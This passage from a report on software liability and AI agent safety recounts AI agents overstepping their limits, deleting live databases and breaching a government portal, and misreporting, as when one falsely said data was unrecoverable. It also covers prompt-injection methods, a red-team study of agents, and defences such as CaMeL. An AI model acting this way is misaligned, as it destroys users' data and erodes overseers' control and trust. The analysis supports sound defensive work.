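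Government advice can gain legal force indirectly. Livesay (2025), in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input*, reported that people in the industry saw the list as a possible basis for software liability. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care. A vendor sued over a new product written in C can argue that many of its competitors also use C. The customer's lawyer could now reply that two federal agencies had called the practice dangerous. That would weaken the vendor's defence, though it would not settle the case.

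The Secure by Design pledge involved more commitment because companies signed it. About 300 had done so by April 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). They promised to work on seven goals, such as eliminating default passwords and reducing at least one class of vulnerability, which each company could choose. A company could therefore meet the vulnerability goal by preventing attackers from slipping commands into its databases, without changing its C code.

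In June 2025, under a new president, CISA and the NSA published another joint guide. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* still called memory-safe languages "the most comprehensive mitigation" for memory errors and encouraged organisations to adopt them. By then, memory errors had fallen from about 70 percent of Microsoft's CVE entries in 2016 to about 50 percent, according to CPO Magazine.

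### After the deadline

It is hard to say how many software makers published a roadmap, because the guidance created no register of them. It also created no way to check whether a company was following its roadmap. Customers who wanted to compare suppliers had to search each supplier's website.

Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led Secure by Design, resigned in April 2025, before the date arrived. The administration was cutting CISA's staff at the time. TechRadar's *Most of CISA’s senior leaders are leaving the agency* reported leadership departures at five of the agency's six operational divisions and six of its ten regional offices.

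In September 2026, CISA again argued for removing recurring weaknesses at the source and shifting the burden from defenders to software makers (Zorz, 2026, *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*). Lord and Zabierek now continue the work outside the agency. *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that they wanted to develop it further.

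The government gave up more when it dropped the attestation form. After a 2021 order by President Biden, the White House budget office had told agencies to collect a signed form from companies that sold them software. On the form, a company stated that it followed certain secure development practices, but it did not have to say which language its product was written in. A company could lose the sale if it refused to sign, and it risked a lawsuit under the False Claims Act if it lied. In its 2023 strategy, the government had promised to use that law against contractors who knowingly misrepresented their security practices.

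In June 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a plan to add the collection of these forms to federal purchasing rules, a step that Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) describes as an early sign of disfavour. On 23 January 2026 the budget director, Russell Vought, ended the requirement. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), he called it "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still ask for the form.

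Steve Lipner, who had helped run Microsoft's security work and now heads the industry association SAFECode, disagreed about the burden. He wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode did not find the form "especially burdensome", because any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet its requirements. His main concern had been that it covered only some of the recommended practices. SAFECode's view may not represent a vendor with ten employees, which would have to create records that Microsoft already keeps. Vought's word "unproven" is fairer, since a statement about a company's methods is weak evidence of how many flaws remain in its product.

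Vought also wrote that each agency head is "ultimately responsible" for the security of the software on the agency's network. This returns to customers some of the responsibility that the 2023 strategy had tried to move to makers. Small agencies may not have the staff to question their suppliers closely. Vendors could also face more paperwork. If 20 agencies each write their own questions, a vendor that used to sign one form may have to answer 20 sets of questions.

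### Two European laws

The Cyber Resilience Act applies directly in every EU country. It covers almost any hardware or software product that can connect to a device or a network, except some that other laws already regulate. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, send details within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of having a fix.

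The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. A maker must assess its product's security risks and design the product accordingly. It may not sell a product with a known exploitable vulnerability, and the settings must be secure by default. It must also supply free security updates, normally for at least five years. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €50 million.

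The Act does not require a memory-safe language, so the company that sells the greeting program could keep it in C. Canaries would count in the company's favour, because the Act lists mitigations among the measures that makers should take. The company would break the law if it knew about the overflow and sold the program anyway, and if it learned of the overflow later, it would have to fix it without delay. The Act therefore makes memory errors more expensive without forbidding the practices that produce them, and a maker tired of reports and urgent updates may decide to change languages.

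The EU's Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people harmed by defective products. The EU has held makers strictly liable for such products since 1985, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The revised directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software. Member states must write it into national law by that date. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If a company refuses to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume this if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act may help an injured person win.

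Two provisions matter especially for memory errors. A maker's liability is not reduced because someone else, such as an attacker, also contributed to the damage. The maker also cannot exclude its liability by contract, so an "as is" licence does not block an injured person's claim.

The kinds of damage covered are narrow, however. Suppose an attacker uses an overflow in the greeting program to get into Ann's home computer:

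- If the attacker destroys her family photographs, Ann can claim the cost of recovering them.
- If the attacker destroys her employer's customer records, the employer can claim nothing under the directive, which protects only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes.
- If the attacker reads her letters but changes nothing, the directive does not treat the loss of privacy as damage, though other laws may.

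A leak like Heartbleed would therefore mostly fall outside the directive, as would the losses of business customers. The directive does not require a memory-safe language either. A maker can escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That would be hard to show for a buffer overflow, which tools such as AddressSanitizer were built to find.

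### What counts as memory-safe?

Suppose a hospital asks for a "memory-safe" system to monitor its patients, and four companies apply:

- The first has written its product in Rust, with 4 percent of the code in unsafe blocks.
- The second uses Python, which runs on an interpreter written in C.
- The third uses C with canaries and address randomisation.
- The fourth uses C on a CHERI processor, a research design now reaching products, in which the hardware stores limits with each address and stops any access outside them.

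All four could claim to meet the request, and the hospital would have no agreed way to tell which do. A court would have the same difficulty if a patient sued.

*It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety*, written by 21 researchers and practitioners, proposes a standard to fill this gap. The standard would define levels of protection without favouring any technology, so either Rust or CHERI could meet a request for "strong" memory safety. Canaries and randomisation would count as a weaker level, because they rely on luck or on secrets that an attacker can discover. The third company would then have to admit that its product offers less protection than the fourth's. The standard would also include guidance on how much unsafe code is acceptable in a Rust product.

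Governments could then write rules that laboratories can test products against. In one of the group's examples, all wireless access points and similar network equipment shipped after 2034 would need strong memory safety. A liability law could use the same definitions to decide which companies qualify for a safe harbour. Google similarly called for a common framework with measurable criteria in February 2025, according to Slashdot's *Google Calls for Measurable Memory-Safety Standards for Software*.

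Several members of the group work on CHERI, and the extended version of their proposal acknowledges support from Arm, Google and Microsoft. They have an interest in a standard that does not simply require Rust. But neutrality is also good policy, because a rule that named particular languages in 2022 might have excluded Fil-C, which stops nearly all memory errors in existing C programs.

Under the group's timetable for the proposal, almost all newly deployed security-critical systems would be memory-safe by about 2037, and ordinary systems would follow in the decade after that.

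### Small firms and volunteers

Legal duties cost small companies more per customer. If assessing a product's risks and documenting its design costs €50,000, a company with 500,000 customers pays 10 cents per customer, while a company with 500 customers pays €100. Rules meant to restrain large vendors could therefore protect those vendors from smaller rivals.

The European laws give small firms some relief. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, they can use simpler documentation and cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. Under the directive, a large company that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree not to recover damages from that firm. But small firms still have to build secure products, because an overflow in their software is just as dangerous to customers.

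Volunteers have a stronger objection to liability. It might have led OpenSSL's poorly funded developers, for example, to stop publishing their software. Open-source organisations raised this concern when the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022. The final Act exempts open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business, and the directive has a similar exemption. Foundations that support open-source projects used in commercial products have lighter duties, such as keeping a security policy, and cannot be fined.

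A company that puts a free library into its own product is also responsible for the library's flaws. This places responsibility on the party that earns money from the code and can afford to have it checked. In their guidance, CISA and the FBI likewise advise software makers to examine the open-source components they use and help maintain them. The risk is that companies will send volunteers long questionnaires instead of money or repairs.

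### Did governments lead or follow?

Governments followed software companies on the facts about memory errors. Lord's case, written for CISA, depended on the companies' figures. Besides the 70 percent shares at Microsoft and Chromium, Lord cited a Mozilla study in which 32 of 34 serious bugs were memory errors. Lord also cited a count by Google's Project Zero team, which found that memory errors made up 39 of the 58 flaws that attackers had used before the software's makers knew of them. Android's developers had begun moving new work to memory-safe languages around 2019, three years before the NSA's guidance. The advice to start with new components also resembles what Google was already doing.

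When the US government tried to lead by ordering the use of Ada, many of its own suppliers ignored the order. By 2022, its advice was more credible because it could point to companies that had already switched to memory-safe languages, and to one such language that suited systems software. But there is little evidence that the advice changed what companies did. Most of Android's improvement in memory safety came from a decision made before the government gave this advice. ONCD (2024) was published with a page of supporting statements from companies and academics, which suggests that much of its audience already agreed.

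Governments did lead on the question of who should be responsible for the harm. Google and Microsoft had their own reasons to reduce memory errors, even without a new liability rule. A vendor whose customers bear nearly all the damage lacks such reasons, and American government advice did not supply one. The European laws may give vendors a reason, at least for products sold in Europe, but the laws' main duties are too new to have produced results.

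## Who is blamed when an AI agent does damage?

When an AI agent does damage, about as many people could be blamed as for the greeting program. A user gives the agent a task, and a deployer (the person or organisation that puts it to work) gives it access to files and accounts. One company trains the model, another may build the agent around it, and others run the services it can reach. People have blamed all of these. Unlike `strcpy`, the agent itself is also blamed, and it sometimes accepts the blame.

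### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a token, a kind of password for programs, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send the delete command. The volume held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and neither Cursor nor Railway asked anyone to confirm it. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no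 record of the customers who came to collect cars.

The two companies disagree about the token. Crane had created it to add and remove web addresses. He wrote that Railway never warned him it could also delete data, and that every Railway token had full powers. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace or project, but that this one covered the whole account. He conceded that Railway's steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave more access than the job needed. In both accounts, the customer held a more powerful token than he realised, and the design made this mistake easy, much like the identical levers in the B-17.

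Crane blamed Cursor, which had advertised protection against destructive commands. He blamed Railway more, because its API, the interface programs use to control its service, deleted volumes immediately and Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data. He left Anthropic's responsibility for a later article. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permitted token (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). On Railway's forum, someone answering sungkhum's question, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, blamed Crane for keeping his key "in a random file".

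Railway had given customers who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion ordered by a program could not be undone. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days before PocketOS did. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told that customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation said.

Crane first thought that three months of bookings were gone. But Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere, and it restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper and Crane getting in touch on the Sunday. It then applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

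### Replit and Amazon

A similar deletion had happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, had spent nine days building an application with an agent from Replit. He ordered it to stop changing things and, by SaaStr's count, warned it eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but Fortune (2025) reported that he restored it himself.

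Lemkin blamed Replit for the deletion, while the trade publication The Stack blamed him in its headline. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the deletion "should never be possible". He promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV, and Replit began to separate test databases from live ones automatically. SaaStr asked "Our fault?" in its own account because it had not realised that its test and live versions shared one database. Replit's product worked that way at the time, so a more careful customer might have noticed the danger but could not easily have removed it.

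By contrast, Amazon blamed "user error", not its AI agent, for a 13-hour interruption to part of its cloud business in December 2025. According to GeekWire, the *Financial Times* cited four people who said that engineers had let the agent, Kiro, make changes and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon said that someone had set access controls wrongly, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It added that the interruption affected only a service that shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. The only new safeguard it named was a mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems.

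Amazon is right that narrower access would have prevented the damage. Broad access let the agent delete the environment, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose deletion as a repair. Gizmodo pointed out that a person could have made this error but didn't. Amazon built Kiro, sells it to customers and employs the engineers who used it. Calling the event user error protected the product by shifting blame to Amazon's own staff, much as "pilot error" once shifted blame from cockpit design to pilots.

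### Five explanations

Each of these disputes uses one or more of the same five explanations:

| Explanation | Where it appears | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The user gave the agent too much access | Amazon on its engineers; the forum reply about Crane | Why broad access was easy to give by mistake |
| The deployer had no separate backup | Crane's advice to other Railway customers to check theirs | That Railway had sold its copies as backups |
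| The service allowed instant, permanent deletion | Crane on Railway | That nobody had asked the agent to delete anything |
| The maker supplied a flawed agent | Crane on Cursor; Lemkin on Replit | Who let the agent near live data |
| The agent "went rogue" | Cooper on PocketOS | Everyone who decided what the agent could reach |

These explanations are all true, so anyone who names one as the cause is choosing among them. A narrower token, a recent copy of the data held by another company, a delay before deletion, or an agent that stopped to ask would each have been enough to save PocketOS.

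It is easier to settle who can prevent the damage than who is to blame for it. Crane can protect one company by moving his token somewhere safer. Railway's delay protects all of its customers, including those who have never thought about tokens, but it doesn't protect data that an agent deletes from a laptop or another host. Only the makers of the agent and its model can reduce that risk everywhere at once.

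People who use an agent at home depend most on its makers. Crane mentions someone who asked Cursor to find duplicate articles, and it deleted their dissertation, their programs and the operating system. Such a person is both user and deployer, and has no colleague to set narrower permissions or keep a second copy.

Makers sometimes warn of such losses. According to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), several developers reported in July that the model had deleted files and whole databases without permission, after OpenAI had described the risk. A warning gives deployers a reason to take precautions, so ignoring it can be careless. It also proves that the maker knew of the risk, as the warning about `gets` in the C library's manual did.

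### When the tool apologises

After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent why. It replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had "violated every principle I was given". Replit's agent told Lemkin, "This was a catastrophic failure on my part", and said that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty.

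Crane presented the reply as a confession, "the agent on the record, in writing". But a language model writes such an answer afterwards, in response to a conversation that now includes an upset customer asking what went wrong. The logs can be used to check its account of which command it sent and whether it opened Railway's documentation first, but not whether it "guessed" or "panicked". Replit's agent was wrong even about a plain fact, whether the data could be recovered. Lemkin later told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

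In *Rethinking Autonomy*, Navneet and Chandra (2025) worry that a word like "panicked" makes developers think the tool has human understanding and trust it with too much control. Navneet and Chandra did not test this, and a tool's admission that it panicked might just as well make developers trust it less.

The confessions resemble the accounts that engineers give in a blameless postmortem. An engineer who gives one will probably be more careful next time, but the agent's apology to Crane did not change the model that other customers were using, and apologizing carried no risk for the agent. Crane made better use of the confession by citing it to show that Cursor's written safety rules had been in place and had failed.

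Logs are usually better evidence of what happened than an agent's apology. METR, which evaluates AI models, catalogues failures in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In 25 of the incidents, the agent both went beyond its task and deceived someone about it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

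### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a system they barely control fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI designers push difficult decisions down to operators and users, and can then describe a bad outcome as misuse. For example, if a hospital's chatbot recommends a dangerous medicine, the hospital may blame the nurse who was supposed to catch the mistake. The paper's title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on dangerous cars, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.

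One of their cases is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its automated system failed to recognise her as she crossed the road with a bicycle. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, and she bore some of the blame, since US accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But researchers had known since at least 1983 that people who only supervise a machine tend to lose concentration, and Uber had built a system that depended on her staying alert.

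Kroll and colleagues also stress that accidents can happen when every component works as intended. The PocketOS incident nearly fits. Railway's API accepted a valid token, as it would have from any program, and the token had exactly the powers Railway had given it. The agent was the exception, because it broke rules PocketOS and Cursor had written down. Kroll and colleagues criticize efforts to make models safer when these replace work on the whole system. In this case, better work on either the model or the system might have saved the data.

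An experiment on car crashes suggests that outsiders will blame a person more than a machine when both make mistakes. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge imaginary accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second one who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, for instance when the second wrongly overrode the first, participants put more blame on that driver, whether human or machine. When a person and a machine shared control, and the main driver made a mistake that the second failed to correct, participants blamed the machine less.

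If people judge AI agents similarly, a flawed agent will get less of the blame whenever its user has also made a mistake, which is most of the time. Awad and colleagues feared that this tendency would make the public underreact to faults in automated cars. But their participants were judging strangers in invented stories. Crane and Lemkin had lost their own data, and both mostly blamed the companies.

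### Does an approval prompt create a crumple zone?

Many agents ask their user for permission before they run a command. This appears to give the user control, and it also creates a record that the user agreed.

Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day, and one request in 2,000 would destroy something important. Over 240 working days, the user sees 24,000 requests, 12 of them dangerous. A user who spots 90 percent of dangerous requests has a 72 percent chance of missing at least one of the 12 (1 − 0.9^12), and a user who spots 99 percent still has an 11 percent chance. Skill is not enough to prevent every mistake here, just as it was not enough when programmers had to keep track of buffer lengths. But the user may still be blamed for a single miss, because the log will show that they clicked "yes".

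The approval prompt may also leave out what the user needs to know. At PocketOS, the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which did not show whether it held test data or the live database. If Cursor had shown Crane that command and he had believed the agent was working only on staging, he might well have approved it. The data would still have been lost, and commenters on the forum would have had a stronger case for blaming him.

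A different prompt would have given Crane real control. He wanted services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete itself, such as having a person type the name of the volume or confirm by email or text message. If Railway had told him that he was about to delete the live database and all its backups, and he had typed the volume's name anyway, it would be fair to hold him responsible. So an approval prompt makes the user a moral crumple zone only when it appears too often for the user to read or gives too little information for the user to judge the action.

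Some users choose to switch off the approval prompts, and a company that does this on a system full of customers' data takes a serious risk. But a person who has already approved thousands of harmless requests is in much the same position as the office workers who wrote down their passwords because they had to learn a new one every month.

### What "rogue" leaves out

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) describes the opposite of a moral crumple zone. When people say that a model "went rogue", they blame the machine, which shields the people behind it. Singhal traces a model's judgement to the people who wrote its training data, ranked its answers and wrote the principles it learned from. Others set the thresholds at which its developer adds safeguards. A model can go rogue only by breaking a rule that some of these people set, and another company's policy might allow the same behaviour.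 Singhal therefore wants incident reports to state "who decided, not only what the model did".

At PocketOS, that question has useful answers. Someone at Railway decided that the API should delete volumes immediately. Crane decided to keep a token in a file, and Cursor relied at least partly on written instructions to restrain the agent. As the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the rules forbade what the agent did, but the token allowed it. He reports that the chairman of the US trade regulator also objects to treating AI tools as people.

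But nobody decided that the agent should delete the database. Singhal accepts that training can produce behaviour that none of the contributors anticipated, and asking "who decided?" can miss this. If investigators look only at tokens and permissions, they may overlook a model's tendency to break its instructions when it meets an obstacle. Another deployer with tighter permissions will then encounter the same tendency in some other form.

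Using the word "rogue" doesn't always deflect blame from the company, either. Cooper's phrase "rogue customer AI" placed the fault on the customer's side, but Lemkin had blamed the maker, writing that "Replit goes rogue".

### When there is no customer to blame

Some agents have done damage while their own developers were running them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got past the access controls of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and opened non-public files. OpenAI told the government on 10 September. It said the agent had seen only aggregate data and file names, and no patient records (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*).

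Prime Minister Anthony Albanese blamed OpenAI. He raised the matter with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the government began a forensic investigation, Open Magazine reported in *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). Much of his complaint was about the delay of nearly three months, which Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) focused on.

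The breach is one of 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by mid-October. Anthropic published a similar report that month, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had acted on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police, like Albanese, objected to how long the company took to tell them.

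In cases like these, the developer trains the model, sets the task and grants the access, so it cannot blame a customer for being careless. The dispute is instead about whether the company noticed the damage and how soon it told the people affected. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations. People had chosen to allow that access, although the report's title refers to the model's "unintended actions".

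OpenAI had already promised to disclose more after a press report revealed that its agents had run their own message board on a German wiki. The company said it had considered the episode similar to cases it had already shared, but that its disclosure practices "need to expand", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits". The published cases have the same weakness as the pilots' accounts that Fitts and Jones collected, since they include only what somebody noticed and was willing to report.

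### Fault shared among strangers

Blame is harder to assign when a stranger gives the orders. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with their own email accounts, a shared chat service and the power to run commands. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

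In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to protect a secret contained in an email. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it disabled its whole email system, without the owner's knowledge and without properly checking that the secret was gone. Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault, and name five candidates:

- the stranger who made the request
- the agent that carried it out
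- the owner, who had not restricted who could give it orders
- the developers of the software around the model, who let it run any command
- the company whose training produced a model that could be talked into this

In another case, a researcher got an agent to store a link to a "constitution", a set of rules that the researcher could edit later. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. If the second agent had done damage by following those rules, its owner would have been attacked by someone who had never contacted either of them.

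Shapira and colleagues conclude that responsibility for such agents is currently neither clear nor enforceable, and they do not settle who is at fault. Their study shows that these failures can happen, but it was not meant to measure how often they do. The researchers also chose to let the agents run commands without restriction, which a cautious company would not do.

Still, their list can be narrowed. They use "responsibility" only for people and institutions, which rules out the agent. The stranger is at fault as an attacker would be, but stopping one stranger doesn't prevent another from making the same request. An owner can restrict one agent, if the software allows it and the owner knows to do it. The developers of that software and of the model choose the default settings and behavior that every owner starts with. These developers may be no more to blame than the owner for the damage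 to this email system, but they can prevent far more of the same damage in future.

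## Can AI agents be made safe by design, as languages were?

Languages could enforce memory safety because three things were true of memory errors:

- People could define the forbidden event exactly. Writing to position 8 of an eight-byte buffer is out of bounds, whatever the program is for.
- A machine could check for the event, either before the program ran or at each access.
- Exceptions carried a mark, such as Rust's `unsafe`, so reviewers knew where the compiler's guarantee stopped.

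Some rules for AI agents meet all three conditions. "This agent may not delete storage volumes" describes an exact event, and the company that hosts the volumes can refuse the request automatically. Anyone who wants an exception has to issue a more powerful token, and the company can keep a list of those tokens. "Don't delete anything we still need" doesn't meet all three, because only the customer knows what it still needs, and its staff may disagree about that.

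Developers often write their rules in a file called CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code reads before starting work. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 of these files and found 870 security rules in them, using an AI model to sort the sentences and two security practitioners to check a sample. Claude Code also has built-in controls that block an action before the agent can take it, but only about 4 to 16 percent of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be. "Do not run rails credentials" has a matching control because it names a single command, while "Never commit secrets or tokens" has none because no built-in control can recognise a secret in a file. A separate scanning program could catch many secrets, so the figure is low partly because Claude Code's built-in controls don't cover everything a machine can check.

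The file also fails the third condition because it doesn't show developers which rules the software enforces and which depend on the model's judgement.

### Limits that hold whatever the agent intends

The simplest boundary is a token with limited permissions. After PocketOS lost its database, Crane asked for tokens that customers could limit by operation, environment and resource. A token that can only change web addresses cannot delete a database, whether an agent, an employee or a thief is using it. Railway also offers a connection for agents that leaves no token on the customer's disk. According to Abdelwahab, the connection uses short-lived tokens and lets the customer choose which projects the agent can reach.

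A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent can use. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes the sandbox for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the folders the user has selected, and the user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine. The user can also let the agent read and change files in a folder but not delete them. With that setting, if Ann asks the agent to tidy her photographs, it can sort and rename them but can't delete any it mistakes for duplicates. It might still spoil a photograph by overwriting it.

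Reversible deletion limits the damage from mistakes that nobody prevented. Railway now waits 48 hours before deleting data, so a mistaken deletion can be undone if somebody notices it in that time. It also delays the deletion of backups. A delay works for stored data but not for an email, which the sender usually can't take back.

A boundary enforces only what its designers specified. Cowork had to contact Anthropic's servers, so the sandbox allowed it. An outsider then showed that the agent could upload a user's files to a stranger's account on those servers. The sandbox had worked as designed, but its designers had thought about where data could go and not about whose account would receive it. Anthropic now blocks requests that don't carry the token for the user's own session.

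### Data taken for instructions

In a prompt injection, an agent reads text written by someone else and wrongly treats it as instructions. Suppose a recruiter asks an AI system to score job applications, and one candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the system to approve them for interview. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the system may obey the hidden sentence.

The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a form field, such as the one for a customer's name, and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the customer's text separately, so the database never treats the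 text as a command. Similarly, non-executable memory stops a computer from running code that an attacker inserts through a buffer overflow.

David C argues that language models have no such line to enforce. A model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the CV as data or train the model to give it less weight, but this only makes the attack less likely to work. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fixed the way SQL injection was. He calls the model "inherently confusable" and recommends using ordinary software to limit what it can do. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email should have no more power than the developer would give that stranger. If the remaining risk is still too high, the task may not suit a language model.

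Training and monitoring can block many attacks even without such a line. In a test Anthropic published in August 2026, an outside firm made 720 attempts to inject instructions into Claude models running with the company's automatic safeguards, and none succeeded. But even if the attempts were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of about one in 240 (3/720), and an attacker who can send thousands of emails may need only one success.

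### Plans that a stranger's text cannot change

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Suppose Ann asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to Boris:

1. A planning model sees Ann's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to Boris.
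2. A quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it cannot send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and can check this against a policy before each action.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to email the whole company, it may lead the quarantined model to write a strange summary, but the program still sends only one message, to Boris. If Ann had asked the agent to use whatever address appeared in the notes, the hidden text could have changed the address. A policy in the third step could then stop the program from sending private data there.

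The CaMeL paper, which David C's article recommends, doesn't refute his claim about models, since the quarantined model is as easy to fool as before. But it weakens the contrast with SQL injection. Parameterised queries send text to the database by a separate route rather than making the database better at recognising malicious text, and CaMeL does much the same for an agent's choice of actions.

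The cost is that agents complete fewer tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with five models in systems where several agents work together. They also found a gap. When one agent passes a summary to another, the second may treat the summary as instructions from its user, even though each agent has its own CaMeL protection. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, makes agents pass instructions and untrusted data separately. They measured attacks on one set of tasks and usefulness on another:

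| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks, GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks, GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Change in completed tasks, average | – | −21.6 points | −24.8 points |
| Change in completed tasks, two strongest models | – | −13.4 points | −14.3 points |

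Bounds checks slowed many programs by only 1 or 2 percent, so losing 13 tasks in every hundred is a serious drawback. CaMeL also takes longer to run than simple filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026). A company using GPT-5.5 might doubt the benefit, since no attack in the test worked on that model anyway. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might work, because attacks in larger tests have succeeded against every leading model included.

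CaMeL is least useful when the right plan depends on the untrusted text. If Boris emails Ann a list of ten jobs and she tells her agent to do them, the planning model can't plan the jobs without reading the list. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, a Microsoft design that can ask Ann to vouch for the email. If she does, the agent treats it as trusted and does all ten jobs without asking again. With one older OpenAI model, Prudentia completed 59 percent of a set of test tasks without human approval, compared with 24 percent for an ordinary agent that had to ask before every important action. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons made strict designs look worse than they are, because they tested those designs without human help against unprotected agents that would need a lot of human help in practice.

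*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines one kind of prompt injection exactly. It compares an agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. An injection causes a leak only if an attacker can learn something from the real agent that they could not have learned from the imaginary one. Suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. A hidden instruction to send the calendar would not cause a leak, because the attacker could have got it by asking for a meeting, but a hidden instruction to send her password reset code would.

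Dongol then proved, with a computer checking every step, that a simple defence prevents these leaks. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the surrounding software permanently removes every tool that an injection could use. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injected instruction triggers a single action. The defence also makes the agent less useful, because without its email tool it can't answer the message it has just read. The definition requires a plan fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover agents whose model chooses each action as it goes, which is how coding agents usually work.

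### Asking people to be careful

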